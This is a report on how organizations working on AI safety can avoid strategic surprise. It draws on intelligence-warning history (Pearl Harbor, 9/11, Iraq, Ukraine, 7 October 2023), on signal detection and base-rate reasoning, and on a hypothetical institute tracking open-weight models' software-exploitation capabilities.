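# How organizations working on AI can avoid missing strategic surprises

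## What strategic surprise and strategic warning are

A strategic surprise is a major development that an organization did not expect or prepare for, and that makes its current plans wrong. The standard example is Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor, the US naval base in Hawaii, on 7 December 1941. Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor* (1962), the best-known study of the attack, describes how the United States was unprepared even though it could read top-secret Japanese codes. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* (Copple, 2024) lists other evidence. Almost a year earlier, a rear admiral in Hawaii had told the Navy's leaders that Japan's first blow would probably be an air strike on the base. Ten days before the attack, the Navy issued a war warning. On the morning of the attack, radar operators reported approaching aircraft about an hour before the bombing, but the duty officer thought they were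 American bombers and told the operators to disregard them. Yet according to Northridge's CIA article, also titled *Pearl Harbor*, nobody in the defense establishment suspected that a Japanese fleet was near Hawaii.

An organization can be surprised by something that one of its own members predicted if its plans didn't take the prediction into account. The economist Thomas Schelling made this point in his foreword to Wohlstetter's book, in a passage that SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on strategic surprise* (2018) reproduces. For Schelling, surprise includes dangers that everyone assumed somebody else was handling, decisions delayed by internal disagreement, and procrastination. It also includes people's inability to rise to the occasion "until they are sure it is the occasion", by which time it is usually too late.

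Strategic warning means telling decision-makers, early enough for them to act, that an important threat or change is emerging and calls for a decision. Tactical warning is notice of the time, place or form of a specific event that is about to happen. Recipients can do much less with tactical warning. Cynthia Grabo, a warning analyst for the US Department of Defense for thirty years, points out in *Warning Intelligence* (1987) that it leaves almost no time to move forces, let alone work out a policy. American and British intelligence gave their governments strategic warning three months before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Copple counts the field hospitals that appeared near the border a few days before the invasion as tactical warning.

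Proctor (2024), in *The Warning Renaissance*, found the definitions so contradictory that he would retire both terms, but the underlying distinction is still worth keeping. If an AI organization learns on Monday that a developer will release a dangerous model on Thursday, it has time to telephone people but not to hire staff, build new tests or get a law changed.

Two more terms come from the study of Pearl Harbor. Signal is the evidence that points to the coming event, and noise is the mass of irrelevant or misleading evidence around it. The two are rarely easy to tell apart at the time. For example, the Japanese carriers kept radio silence on their way to Hawaii, and Edward Layton, a US naval intelligence officer, assumed from the lack of radio traffic that they were still in home waters. A false alarm is a warning of something that does not happen.

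### Safety organizations and what they can observe

Strategic warning developed inside governments, but businesses and nongovernmental organizations do similar work. The book reviewed in *Strategic Warning Intelligence*, in Strategic Studies Quarterly, covers both. This report focuses on safety organizations, meaning those that work to reduce risks from AI. Many of the surprises they need to worry about are capability shifts, which are changes in what AI systems can do that are large enough to alter an organization's priorities.

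This report uses three technical terms repeatedly. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its weights, the numbers that training produced, so anyone can download, run and modify it, and nobody can recall it. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models.

| Safety organization | What it can observe | What would be a strategic surprise |
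|---|---|---|
| A developer's safety team | Its own unreleased models and how staff use them; little of what rivals hold privately | A model already in internal use has a dangerous ability that the safeguards do not cover |
| An outside evaluator | Public models, and private ones for as long as developers grant access | Its tests no longer separate dangerous models from safe ones |
| A research nonprofit | Public models, papers and developers' own reports | Developers change how they build models, and its research no longer applies |
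| A funder | Grant applications, grantees' results, expert advice | The problem behind a five-year program becomes urgent in the first year |
| A government institute | Models that developers submit, disclosures the law requires, some intelligence on other countries | A developer at home or abroad reaches a dangerous capability before any agency has a plan for it |

Nobody in the table sees everything, and the bodies with the most authority may see little. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that unless officials can see developers' work, a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before they know it exists. Access alone would not be enough, because the tests are also weak. The Atlantic Council's *AI is sprinting past human control. Can testing and evaluation catch up?* (2026) argues that frontier AI is exposing the limits of today's testing systems.

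### The five steps of warning

Turning evidence into a useful response takes five steps. Somebody has to notice the evidence, interpret it correctly and pass the interpretation on to a person with the authority to change plans. That person then has to believe it and act. Copple follows the strategist Thomas Mahnken, who uses four steps: collection, interpretation, presentation to decision-makers, and their choice of action. It helps to treat belief as a separate step because a warning is useless unless it reaches the decision-maker and convinces him, which Grabo calls an axiom of the trade. For example, according to Copple, the invasion of Ukraine caught France and Germany off guard because they refused to believe that Vladimir Putin was serious.

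The Wexcombe Institute is a hypothetical research nonprofit with 30 staff. It tests how well AI models find and exploit flaws in software, and shares what it learns with the software's maintainers. Its plan for the year assumes that open-weight models will stay at least six months behind the best frontier models at this work. That would give maintainers at least six months to fix flaws before anyone can download a model with the same ability.

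In March a developer publishes a new open-weight model. It would solve 22 of the 40 tasks on Wexcombe's private benchmark. The best earlier open-weight model solved 9, and the leading frontier model, released two months before, solved 24. The gap has shrunk from six months to about two, so the plan is wrong. If all five steps work, the director learns this in March and moves staff to help the maintainers. In each row below, one step fails and the others work.

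| Step | How it breaks at Wexcombe |
|---|---|
| Notice | The testing schedule covers only frontier models, so nobody runs the new one |
| Interpret | The tester decides that the model must have seen the tasks in training, and looks no further |
| Pass on | The tester understands the result and records it in a technical log that the director never reads |
| Believe | The director reads the result, remembers two earlier scares that came to nothing, and sets it aside |
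| Act | The director accepts the result and puts it on the agenda for the planning meeting in November |

In every row, the attacks begin in summer and Wexcombe is as unprepared as it would have been with no evidence. A later inquiry would find that the evidence was in the building in four cases out of five.

The US National Academies describe intelligence judgments as no better than the weakest link in the chain of analysis, but the whole chain can be less reliable than that link. If each of five steps works nine times in ten and failures are independent, the chain works with probability 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, so the organization would miss about two warnings in five. Grabo notes that intelligence services rarely issue a single warning, so real chains get more than one try. But a second try helps less if the same step fails again, and a director who ignored the first report may well ignore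 the next. At Pearl Harbor, the chain failed in several places. The radar contact was misinterpreted, and the Navy's war warning never reached Army intelligence in Hawaii because the two commanders there had orders to share it with as few people as possible.

### Misses and false alarms

An organization that watches for threats can miss a real one or warn of one that never comes. McClelland (2011), in *Use of Signal Detection Theory as a Tool for Enhancing Performance*, explains how these two errors are related using signal detection theory, which engineers first developed for radar. Because evidence varies in strength, an analyst has to decide how strong it must be to justify a warning. Lowering this threshold catches more real threats but also produces more false alarms.

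Suppose that Wexcombe warns of 84 in every 100 developments that turn out to matter, and also of 50 in every 100 that turn out not to. The director tires of the false alarms and asks for stronger evidence. False alarms fall from 50 to 16. Hits fall too, from 84 to 50, so that the institute now misses half of what matters. Its analysts have become neither better nor worse. The theory measures their skill separately from their caution, with the quantity

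d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate),

where z turns a rate into a distance along a bell curve, in standard deviations: 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% about −1. Before the director's request d′ was 1 − 0 = 1. Afterwards it is 0 − (−1), which is also 1.

*Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings* (Brooks and Correia, 2018) examines 31 years of American warnings. In 2011, forecasters warned of about 70% of tornadoes before they touched down. After that year's disasters, especially the one in Joplin, Missouri, there were calls for fewer false alarms. False alarms declined, but from 2013 to 2016 only about 50% of tornadoes had advance warning. Overall skill, on measures like d′, hardly changed, and the mix of strong and weak tornadoes was much the same. Brooks and Correia infer from this pattern that forecasters raised their threshold for issuing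 a warning. The cause is not certain, because the standard length of a warning also dropped from 45 minutes to 30 at the same time. Still, the figures strongly suggest that forecasters reduced false alarms by accepting more missed tornadoes.

The same records show that the trade-off between missed tornadoes and false alarms holds only while forecasters' skill stays the same. Between 1986 and the early 2000s, the share of tornadoes with advance warning rose from about a quarter to nearly 70%, while the proportion of false alarms slowly fell. Part of that gain came from a lower threshold for issuing warnings, and part came from forecasters getting better at telling tornadoes from other storms, which the study credits mostly to new radar.

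McClelland suspects that organizations tend to move the threshold in response to their latest embarrassment. In 1987 the crew of the USS Stark judged an approaching Iraqi jet not to be hostile, and the jet's missiles killed 37 sailors. The next year, in the same waters, the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people aboard. Two incidents are weak evidence, but in laboratory experiments people do shift their thresholds when the consequences of a miss or a false alarm change.

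False alarms also make people less likely to believe later warnings. Early in the Second World War, Hitler repeatedly postponed his attack on Western Europe, so each warning was correct when issued but looked false a few days later. When the attack came on 10 May 1940, neither the French nor the Dutch had alerted their forces. Even so, a warner need not wait for a threat to become likely. Grabo thinks that even a 10% estimate of an attack on Pearl Harbor would probably have led the Navy to disperse the fleet.

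### Where the military comparison holds and where it fails

Nearly all of this theory comes from the study of armies. Much of it applies to AI organizations, because most of the chain runs inside the organization that receives the warning. A tester's log that no director reads fails like a naval message that never reaches the Army. The role of secrecy carries over in part. Developers keep unreleased models private, so outsiders may be judging the state of the field from products that its leaders have already surpassed. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) predicts that other countries will conceal any breakthrough that gives them a strategic advantage, and describes the US defense establishment's current effort as too small to avoid strategic surprise.

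The comparison fails first because much AI progress involves no adversary. Military analysts conventionally treat a threat as a capability joined to a hostile intention, and Grabo regards an adversary's efforts at concealment as perhaps the least predictable part of the work. But *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) observes that people often discover an AI system's unexpected capabilities only after developing and deploying it. In such cases the developer isn't concealing the capabilities, because it doesn't know about them either. Proctor makes a similar criticism about national security in general, arguing that some shocks arise from how a complex system behaves, without anyone intending them, and that the useful question is whether conditions are ripe.

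Warning is easier in some ways when there is no enemy, because AI researchers publish a great deal and few of them try to plant false evidence. But an analyst who studies an army can ask what its commanders want and what their doctrine requires them to do first, and those questions don't apply to an ability that nobody planned. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) notes that capabilities can emerge abruptly and that expert estimates of AI timelines differ by orders of magnitude.

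The other difference is pace. John Gentry and Joseph Gordon, two former intelligence analysts whose work Proctor surveys, say strategic warning comes between six months and two years before the event. An army's preparations also change little from one decade to the next, so a list of things to watch for stays useful. Measures of AI progress go out of date faster. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes systems that have already reached top scores on benchmarks designed to stay difficult for years. In *‘I was seriously wrong’*, Croxton (2026) reports that some experts think superintelligent AI, meaning systems far beyond human ability, could arrive as early as 2027, with AI speeding up the research. If they are roughly right, a two-year warning of that event is no longer possible, and a plan that an organization reviews once a year could be wrong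 for most of the year.

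## Why institutions fail to act on the signals they have

Researchers have argued since the 1960s about which step in the warning process usually fails. Some blame the evidence, which may be too confused or vague to act on. Others blame the analysts who interpret it, the organization that should pass it on, or the leaders who hear the warning and do nothing. An organization with a small budget needs to know which explanation is right because it may not be able to pay for every remedy. Buying better evidence, for example, won't help if the director ignores the evidence the organization already has.

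### Pearl Harbor: noise, expectations or missing evidence

Wohlstetter blamed noise for the surprise at Pearl Harbor. The CIA's *Book review of Pearl Harbor* quotes her as writing, "Never before have we had so complete an intelligence picture of the enemy." But the useful signals reached Washington among a vast number of others, about the war in Europe and possible Japanese moves south or into Siberia. No person or agency ever held all the useful ones at once. The few officials with access to decoded Japanese messages saw them only briefly, had no time to go back over them, and assumed their colleagues would draw the same conclusions.

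Wohlstetter argued that people picked out the wrong signals because they attend to evidence that fits what they already expect. Noise does not explain that choice. Most organizations have a prevailing assumption, a shared belief that shapes how their members read new evidence. *Strategic surprise in the 21st century* (Coyne, Bassi et al., 2026) credits the political scientist Robert Jervis with showing how such assumptions affect the way people read signals even when the data are available. Jervis's best example is Iran in 1978, which he studied for the CIA. The agency's analysts believed that the Shah would use force if protests seriously threatened his rule. He largely held back, so they inferred that the protests were not serious. By the time events could prove them wrong, the Shah was already losing power. Before 7 October 2023, Israel held a similar assumption, that Hamas wanted to avoid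 a major war.

*Surprise Attack* (2004), by the Israeli scholar Ephraim Kam, examines the problem from the victim's side. Analysts can often count an enemy's forces, but they have to infer what the enemy intends to do with them, and they tend to fill the gap with what they already believe. Even reasonable beliefs can mislead them. In September 1962, CIA analysts judged that the Soviet Union was unlikely to put nuclear missiles in Cuba, which would have been out of keeping with its past behavior, but the missiles were already on their way. The CIA's *A Crucial Estimate Relived* describes the painstaking work behind such estimates and concludes that analysts with similar evidence would be prone to the same misjudgment again.

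Erik Dahl, a political scientist who compares failed warnings with successful ones, rejects the premise that the United States had enough evidence in 1941. According to Air University Press, he blames Pearl Harbor on a lack of tactical intelligence as well as on leaders' poor response to the intelligence they had. Wohlstetter's own account gives him some support, since she concedes that none of the last-minute lists of likely targets included Pearl Harbor and that nobody knew the day or the hour. Six months after Pearl Harbor, before the Battle of Midway, American codebreakers worked out where the Japanese fleet would strike and roughly when. Admiral Chester Nimitz believed them and had his carriers waiting. According to START, a research consortium on terrorism, Dahl concludes that success comes from precise tactical intelligence and leaders willing to act on it, not from more imagination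 or better analysis.

The comparison with Midway does not isolate the effect of better evidence, because by June 1942 the United States was also at war and expected further attacks. Dahl's conclusion is also hard to apply in practice, because precise evidence tends to come late, when there is least time to use it.

Norway partly overcame this problem. Norwegian intelligence scholars Bjørn Grønning and Stig Stenslie describe the case in an article for KCSI, the center for intelligence studies at King's College London. Norwegian intelligence had warned in general terms that Russia wanted to buy companies to acquire sensitive technology. Lawmakers responded by giving the government broad powers to intervene. Less than three years later, in March 2021, the government used those powers to stop a Russian attempt to buy Bergen Engines, whose products had military value. The warning was too general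 to identify the deal, but without it the government would have had no legal means of blocking the sale.

### 9/11: organizations, leaders or individuals

In January 2000 the CIA watched a group of al-Qaeda members meet in Malaysia. It learned the full name and passport number of one of them, Khalid al-Mihdhar, and found that he had a US visa. It did not put him on the State Department's watch list until 23 August 2001. Nineteen days later he helped hijack the plane that hit the Pentagon. Zegart (2007), in *Spying Blind*, attributes the delay to the CIA never having been in the habit of putting al-Qaeda members on the list. It had built its procedures for the Cold War, when keeping foreign terrorists out of the country was hardly part of its job.

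Zegart, a political scientist, counts 23 occasions on which the CIA or FBI might have disrupted the September 11 plot. She traces the failures to agency cultures that resisted new tasks, promotion rules that rewarded the wrong work, and a structure in which no one could move resources to match priorities. The government knew about these weaknesses. Between 1991 and 2001, a dozen unclassified studies made 340 recommendations for reforming intelligence. By September 2001 the government had put 35 into effect and done nothing about 268. The FBI had declared terrorism its top priority in 1998, but three years later only 6% of its staff worked on it.

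Many former officials blamed the country's leaders instead. Their best evidence was the weeks around New Year 2000, when President Clinton's senior officials met daily about terrorism and no attack took place. President Bush's officials made no comparable effort in the summer of 2001. Zegart replies that the meetings played no part in the crucial arrest. On 14 December 1999 a customs inspector, Diana Dean, noticed a nervous driver coming off a ferry from Canada. The driver had explosives in his car and planned to bomb Los Angeles airport. Dean remembered no instruction to watch for terrorists, and customs records show no heightened alert. Zegart is right about the arrest, but the meetings may still have helped officials find the suspected terrorist cells it led them to in other cities.

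Others deny that the agencies failed to adapt. Responsible Statecraft (2021) points out that the CIA set up a special unit on Osama bin Laden before he was widely known, and that the intelligence community's public threat assessment in early 2001 named his group as the leading threat to the country. On this view, the strategic warning succeeded, but the agencies lacked tactical detail about the plot. That fits Dahl's theory better than Zegart's, but the facts are compatible with both, because an agency can identify the right group and still have no routine for stopping one of its members at the border.

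The 9/11 Commission, which investigated the attacks for the government, blamed a broader "failure of imagination" across government and society, according to *Erik Dahl reviews Amy Zegart, Spying Blind*.

Uri Bar-Joseph, an Israeli political scientist, gives much more weight to individuals who block warnings. His main example is the head of Israeli military intelligence in 1973. Bar-Joseph says this man let his superiors think a secret listening system was running when he had left it off. Zegart thinks it is dangerous to attribute failures to individuals, because people then expect that replacing a few of them will solve the problem.

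One way to choose between these explanations is to ask whether a capable replacement would have failed too. Robert Mueller took over the FBI a week before the attacks and made its computers a top priority, with the support of Congress and the White House. By February 2005 the bureau's first major project, an electronic system for case files, had cost $170 million and did not work. In that case the organization seems to have been at fault. But a different head of Israeli intelligence might have switched the listening system on.

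### Whether reform can prevent failure

Betts (1978), in *Analysis, War, and Decision*, argued that no reorganization can eliminate intelligence failures, because evidence is ambiguous, judgment wavers, and reforms decay once the crisis that prompted them has faded. In a passage quoted in Kitchens's *Crisis and Intelligence*, he writes that decision-makers make the crucial mistakes most often, analysts occasionally, and the people who collect information seldom. He calls failure "political and psychological more often than organizational", which is nearly the opposite of what Zegart concluded about 9/11.

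Betts's argument is strongest where fixing one failure causes another. American analysts missed the 1973 war largely because they trusted finished assessments over raw warning signs. The failure in the Cyprus crisis the next year came partly from leaders preferring the latest raw reports to finished assessments. A rule that corrected either habit would have encouraged the other. Formal debate has a similar drawback. If an organization gives every side equal time and resources, it strengthens mistaken arguments along with sound ones and leaves a leader who is not an expert to choose between experts.

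The CIA's review of *Enemies of Intelligence*, a later book by Betts, extends the point to "fusion" centers, which bring together analysts from several agencies. These centers make it easier to share information, but they also reduce competition between analysts and can become large new bureaucracies with barriers of their own. Reform can't remove every cause of surprise. Schelling's list of causes, as SKMurphy reproduces it, ends with genuine novelty introduced by the enemy and sheer bad luck.

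Zegart accepts that even the best systems will sometimes fail, but argues that American intelligence before 9/11 was nowhere near the best. The 268 neglected recommendations support her argument. An organization can be far from the limit Betts describes, with many easy improvements left to make.

The rival theories imply different priorities. If Wohlstetter is right, an organization should bring its evidence together and then make plans that can survive uncertainty, because no amount of evidence will remove it. Jervis and Kam's work suggests putting effort into challenging assumptions, since people will interpret new data through the same beliefs. Zegart would change procedures and promotion rules. Bar-Joseph's cases support choosing people carefully and giving bad news more than one route to the top. Dahl would seek more precise evidence and closer relations between analysts and leaders.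 Betts would mainly advise modest expectations of what any of these measures can achieve.

Coyne and colleagues, a group of Australian national security specialists, argue that surprise now results mostly from institutions combining evidence and making decisions too slowly to keep up with events. Around 2017, for example, Australian intelligence analysts had long recognized China's growing hostility, but the departments that managed relations with China were slow to account for it in their plans. Ministers then had to make security decisions without timely, coordinated advice. Coyne and colleagues give examples of this delay but don't measure it. If they are right, AI organizations are very vulnerable to surprise, because their evidence goes out of date in months.

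### Grading the parts of a warning separately

*Beyond the Binary* (Ikani, 2025) grades three parts of a warning, whereas much of this debate treats a warning as something that either works or fails. Analysis concerns whether analysts understood the threat accurately and in time. Process concerns whether the warning reached people who could act on it. Politics concerns whether those people took it seriously and considered a response on its merits. Of the five steps of warning, analysis covers noticing and interpreting, process covers passing on, and politics covers believing and acting.

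Each part receives one of five grades, from full success to complete failure. A warning can succeed even if the disaster happens. Ikani counts the American warning of Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine as a success because the Biden administration understood and accepted it in time to consider how to respond.

| Case | Analysis | Process | Politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 in the United Kingdom | Significant failure | Complete failure | Significant failure |
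| Russian interference in the 2016 US election | Full success | Significant failure | Moderate success/failure |
| Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014, as seen by the European Union | Moderate success/failure | Near success | Significant failure |

Britain had listed a major public health catastrophe among its gravest risks since 2010, but it planned for influenza. A government risk assessment in 2018 gave pandemic influenza 5 out of 5 for impact and new infectious diseases only 3. People without symptoms spread influenza less than they spread COVID-19, and drugs for influenza already existed, so the plans did not suit COVID-19. An exercise in 2016 had also found the country unready for a severe pandemic of any kind. When COVID-19 arrived, government bodies had no agreed procedure for sharing information with each other. Ministers delayed acting on scientific advice because they worried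 about the economy and how the public would react.

In the American case the analysts did well. Dutch intelligence penetrated the network of the Russian hacking group Cozy Bear in 2014, and by 2015 American agencies knew that the group was inside the Democratic National Committee's computers. An FBI agent telephoned the committee that September, and the switchboard put him through to the help desk. When he reached an employee who listened, the employee doubted that he was from the FBI. The committee did not cooperate fully until June 2016. In July WikiLeaks published 20,000 of the committee's emails. The White House was fairly receptive once the warnings arrived, but officials debated their options for a long time without choosing one.

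Before Russia annexed Crimea, the EU's delegation in Moscow warned that Russia might use the peninsula to retaliate if Ukraine signed an agreement with the EU. The EU's consulate in Crimea reported troop movements, and the Polish and Swedish foreign ministers repeatedly warned their counterparts in person. Other Europeans dismissed the two as hawks on Russia, and several governments had energy interests there to protect. The warnings were also hard to believe. Of 905 international relations scholars who answered a poll on the eve of the intervention, only 14% thought it likely.

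Ikani assigned the grades from 23 public records and chose the cases to illustrate the method, so the cases can't show how often each part fails. They do show why a single verdict is a poor guide to what needs fixing. In one case the warning got no further than a help desk, so better analysts wouldn't have helped. Strengthening one part can also weaken another. In July 2016 the director of national intelligence was still expressing uncertainty in public about who was behind the attacks, because American agencies wanted to keep their evidence secret.

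### Why most alarms about rare events are false

Leaders sometimes dismiss warnings because most alarms about rare events are false, even when the people who raise them are good at their work.

Suppose the Wexcombe Institute checks each month for the release of an open-weight model that matches the best frontier model at exploiting software flaws. The chance of such a release in any month is 1%. The check raises an alarm 80% of the time when there has been a release and 10% of the time when there hasn't. Over 1,000 months, the expected result is 8 correct alarms and 99 false ones.

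| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event happens | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Event does not happen | 99 | 891 | 990 |
| Total | 107 | 893 | 1,000 |

The chance that an alarm is real is therefore

(0.01 × 0.80) / (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.10) = 0.008 / 0.107, or about 7.5%.

The director would hear an alarm about every nine months, and about twelve would be false for each real one. There is a 68% chance that the first five alarms, spread over about four years, would all be false, and by then most directors would have stopped listening.

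Dismissing an alarm would be a mistake, because it raises the chance of the event from 1% to 7.5%. If there is no alarm, the chance falls to about 0.2%. Whether 7.5% is high enough to justify a response depends on how much time and money the response would take. It may not justify abandoning the year's plan, but it would easily justify a few days of further testing.

The calculation also shows that reducing false alarms would do the most to make the check's alarms reliable. Even if the check caught every real event, only 9% of its alarms would be real. If it kept its 80% detection rate and cut its false alarm rate from 10% to 1%, 45% would be real. Wexcombe would need a better test to do this, because raising the alarm threshold would also lower the detection rate.

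Someone who never raises an alarm can look very accurate. Betts repeats a story about a British Foreign Office researcher who served from 1903 to 1950. Every year worried colleagues predicted war and he denied it. He missed both world wars, but boasted that he had been wrong only twice, which is a success rate of about 96%.

False alarms make people less willing to give warnings and less willing to act on them. The United States had already gone on alert in June, July and October 1941 before the attack on Pearl Harbor. Israel's chief of staff took the threat of war seriously in May 1973, and when no war came he lost the standing to argue with his intelligence officers that October. Some apparent false alarms are successes, because an enemy who has lost the advantage of surprise may call off the attack. The analysts who predicted the attack then look wrong, and Grønning and Stenslie warn that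 this damage to their reputation can make intelligence services more cautious next time.

Iraq is the standard example of leaders believing a false warning. Before the 2003 invasion, American intelligence agencies reported that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. President Bush accepted this and went to war, but the weapons did not exist. The intelligence's role in causing the war is disputed, since the administration had other reasons for wanting it. The war killed hundreds of thousands of people, and Grønning and Stenslie use the case to argue that warning of an imaginary threat can do as much harm as missing a real one.

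Jervis also studied the intelligence failure in Iraq and attributed it partly to analysts' expectations. Saddam Hussein had once had weapons of mass destruction and hidden them from inspectors, so analysts took the lack of evidence as a sign that he was hiding them again. A fixed assumption had caused analysts to miss a real danger in Iran, and another now led them to report one that did not exist. A leader who is receptive to warnings offers no protection against false ones, and may make their consequences worse.

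Iraq also made a later warning harder to believe. Ikani attributes French and German disbelief that Russia would invade Ukraine largely to the memory of Iraq, and partly to the fall of Kabul a few months earlier, which had surprised the Americans. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv when the invasion began and had to leave by road.

### How far to trust the case studies

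Hindsight makes signals look clearer than they were. Investigators of 9/11 found a 1995 report that a captured terrorist had planned to fly an airplane into CIA headquarters, and a summer 2001 phone call that mentioned a "terrifying" attack with an airplane. But Zegart points out that American intelligence intercepted several million calls a day. To avoid judging by hindsight, she relies on studies written before the attacks. This improves on most accounts but doesn't fully solve the problem, because she argues that the studies' recommendations were sound partly because they matched what investigators found afterwards. She also accepts that nobody will ever know whether the attacks were preventable.

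Researchers also study failures far more than successes. Failures lead to public inquiries, which publish documents, but "a non-event attracts no attention", as Grabo puts it. It is also rarely possible to prove that a warning averted a disaster. Rose McDermott and Bar-Joseph made the same complaint about the literature in 2017.

This is a serious weakness in the evidence for every theory described here. Suppose that someone ignored a good warning before nine out of ten disasters. If people also ignored good warnings before nine out of ten crises that ended well, then ignoring warnings doesn't explain why the others ended in disaster. Researchers have to study both kinds of crisis, as Zegart did by including the 1999 arrest and Dahl did by including Midway.

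*Contemporary Intelligence Warning Cases*, edited by Grønning and Stenslie, collects 16 short cases covering both successes and failures. In a review of the book, Proctor (2025) found that none of the cases contradicts Dahl and that they generally support his emphasis on tactical warning and receptive leaders. This support is modest because the chapters average about 14 pages and rely on public information, which often can't establish what an intelligence service knew or when.

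Some episodes can be labeled either a success or a failure of intelligence. Historians usually treat the discovery of Soviet missiles in Cuba as a triumph of American intelligence because it gave President Kennedy time to respond. An essay from the Hoover Institution argues that it was an equally striking failure of warning. Both descriptions are reasonable, so a tally of successes and failures would depend on which one the researcher chose.

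None of these works establishes how many warnings intelligence services issued, how many came true, or how many leaders acted on. They describe accurate warnings that leaders ignored only as individual cases, such as the American prediction in October 1990 that Yugoslavia was about to collapse. Without a count, nobody can tell whether a typical service misses one serious threat in twenty or one in two. Manosevitz, in *Does Strategic Warning Intelligence Matter?*, argues that analysts cannot improve their accuracy unless they track their predictions systematically.

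### Looking for the same faults in a safety organization

A safety organization can, with little effort, check itself for the symptoms each theory predicts. Reorganizing around any one theory would be unwise because the evidence is so weak.

| Explanation | Symptom | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Staff collect more papers, test results and rumors than anyone can read | Ask five people separately for the month's most important development, and compare their answers |
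| Expectations | Staff explain away surprising results one at a time | Ask which result would change the current plan, and see whether anyone can name one |
| Organizational structure | The same weakness appears in one review after another | Count last year's recommendations, and how many have an owner, a budget and a deadline |
| A blocking individual | Bad news can reach the director through only one manager | Compare a tester's original report with the version that the director received |
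| Imprecise evidence | Warnings say that AI is advancing quickly, but name no model, ability or date | Reread the last ten warnings and ask what anyone could have done about each |
| Unreceptive leaders | The director agrees with warnings in meetings and nothing changes | Look for a budget, a hire or a schedule that changed because of a warning |
| Alarm fatigue | Staff joke about earlier scares | Count the past year's alarms and how many proved real, then ask the director to guess both numbers |
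| Unavoidable uncertainty | The plan works only if a warning arrives in time | Assume that no warning comes, and work out what the organization could still do in the first week |

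## Israel before 7 October 2023: surprised despite an indicator model and a devil's advocate

On the morning of 7 October 2023, thousands of attackers crossed into southern Israel from the Gaza Strip, the Palestinian territory that the Islamist group Hamas governed. They killed about 1,200 people and took 251 hostages. To prevent such surprises, Israeli military intelligence already had a devil's advocate unit, whose job was to argue against the prevailing view, and an indicator model, a list of observations that officers had agreed in advance would point to a raid from Gaza. The unit's head had warned four times in late September of a confrontation with Hamas, and an officer consulted the model a few hours before the attack.

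### What Israel changed after 1973

On 6 October 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked Israel together, starting the Yom Kippur War. Israeli military intelligence had believed that Egypt would not fight until it had a stronger air force, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt. *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (Hanauer and Connell, 2024) describes how analysts explained away each new sign of war to fit these beliefs. They could not imagine that Egypt's president might try to force Israel to negotiate by starting a war he did not expect to win.

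Israel's political leaders did question the belief. According to *Bringing Politics Back In*, a journal article on the 2023 attack, Prime Minister Golda Meir and her defense minister, Moshe Dayan, repeatedly asked their intelligence chief, Eli Zeira, and others why they were so confident. The answers reassured Meir and Dayan because the two were relying on the secret listening system and did not know that Zeira had left it off. They had good reason to trust the system, which in May 1973 had correctly shown that a large Egyptian exercise was not a cover for war, although two well-placed sources said it was.

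After the 1973 war, an official inquiry, the Agranat Commission, concluded that military intelligence had ample warning. On its recommendation, the army created the devil's advocate unit, known as Ipcha Mistabra, or "on the contrary". The army also gave its regional commands and border divisions stronger intelligence staffs. Ilnai (2024) explains in *'The errors didn't begin on Oct. 7'* that officers near the border were supposed to contradict headquarters when they saw something different on the ground.

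The head of the unit could write to senior decision-makers in the army and the government, and could argue his case in front of the head of military intelligence. Nothing in the published accounts of 2023 suggests that he could order new intelligence collection, raise an alert or require a reply. By then the unit, which The Jerusalem Post calls "small and almost powerless", consisted of one civilian and a few reservists.

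### The plan, the drills and the observers

Israel first learned in 2018 of a Hamas plan to invade, and Ynetnews' *'Jericho Wall'* reports that Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu heard about it then. In the spring of 2022, military intelligence obtained a detailed 40-page version, which the army called Jericho Wall. Under the plan, Hamas would attack on a Sabbath or a Jewish holiday, when fewer soldiers were on duty. It would fire a barrage of rockets and use drones to disable the cameras and remote-controlled guns on the border fence. Gunmen on paragliders and motorcycles would then seize bases and villages. The attack of 7 October followed the plan closely.

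Some officers took the plan seriously. In July 2022 the intelligence officer of the Gaza Division, which guards the border, told senior officers that such an invasion was the gravest threat the army faced there. Later that month General Yaron Finkelman ordered preparations for a war based on the plan, but Zitun writes in *Military intelligence thought it 'knew everything'* that nothing came of the order. Most senior officers thought the plan described forces that Hamas hoped to build one day. Some of them did not know about the 2018 version, so they could not tell that Hamas had been developing the idea for years. Herzi Halevi, who became chief of staff in January 2023, says he first heard of Jericho Wall after the war had begun. Southern Command, the regional headquarters above the division, had prepared for a worst case of about 70 attackers crossing at two places. Zitun puts the actual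 number at around 5,000.

In July 2023, a noncommissioned officer in Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence unit, reported that battalions of Hamas's elite Nukhba force were drilling twice a week to seize Israeli villages. The officer, known as V, called it "a plan designed to start a war". The Gaza Division's intelligence officer, Aryeh Amidror, replied that the scenario was imaginary. Shortly before the attack, V warned again that the plan was no longer only on paper, but she never predicted a date. In September, Unit 8200 described Nukhba rehearsals for capturing outposts and taking hostages. Ilnai found that this report went to the division's intelligence staff but not to the larger staff at Southern Command.

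Amidror denies that he dismissed V. In a court filing described in Israel National News' *Gaza intelligence officer's explosive defense revealed* (2026), he says she found the exercise because he had asked Unit 8200 to look for such things, and that he called a discussion to challenge the prevailing assumption about Hamas. But he did not invite her, and he scheduled it for after the holidays. He also argues that warning of war was not the division's job. The army replied that warning was part of his role, a view that fits the purpose of the reforms after 1973.

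The soldiers who watched the fence through cameras, most of them young women, saw the change too. Men came to the border with maps and dug holes, at first once or twice a week and later every day. Hamas built a replica of an Israeli observation post and practiced attacking it with drones. Superiors told the observers that the men were farmers, and a senior commander threatened one observer with a court-martial if she kept talking "nonsense".

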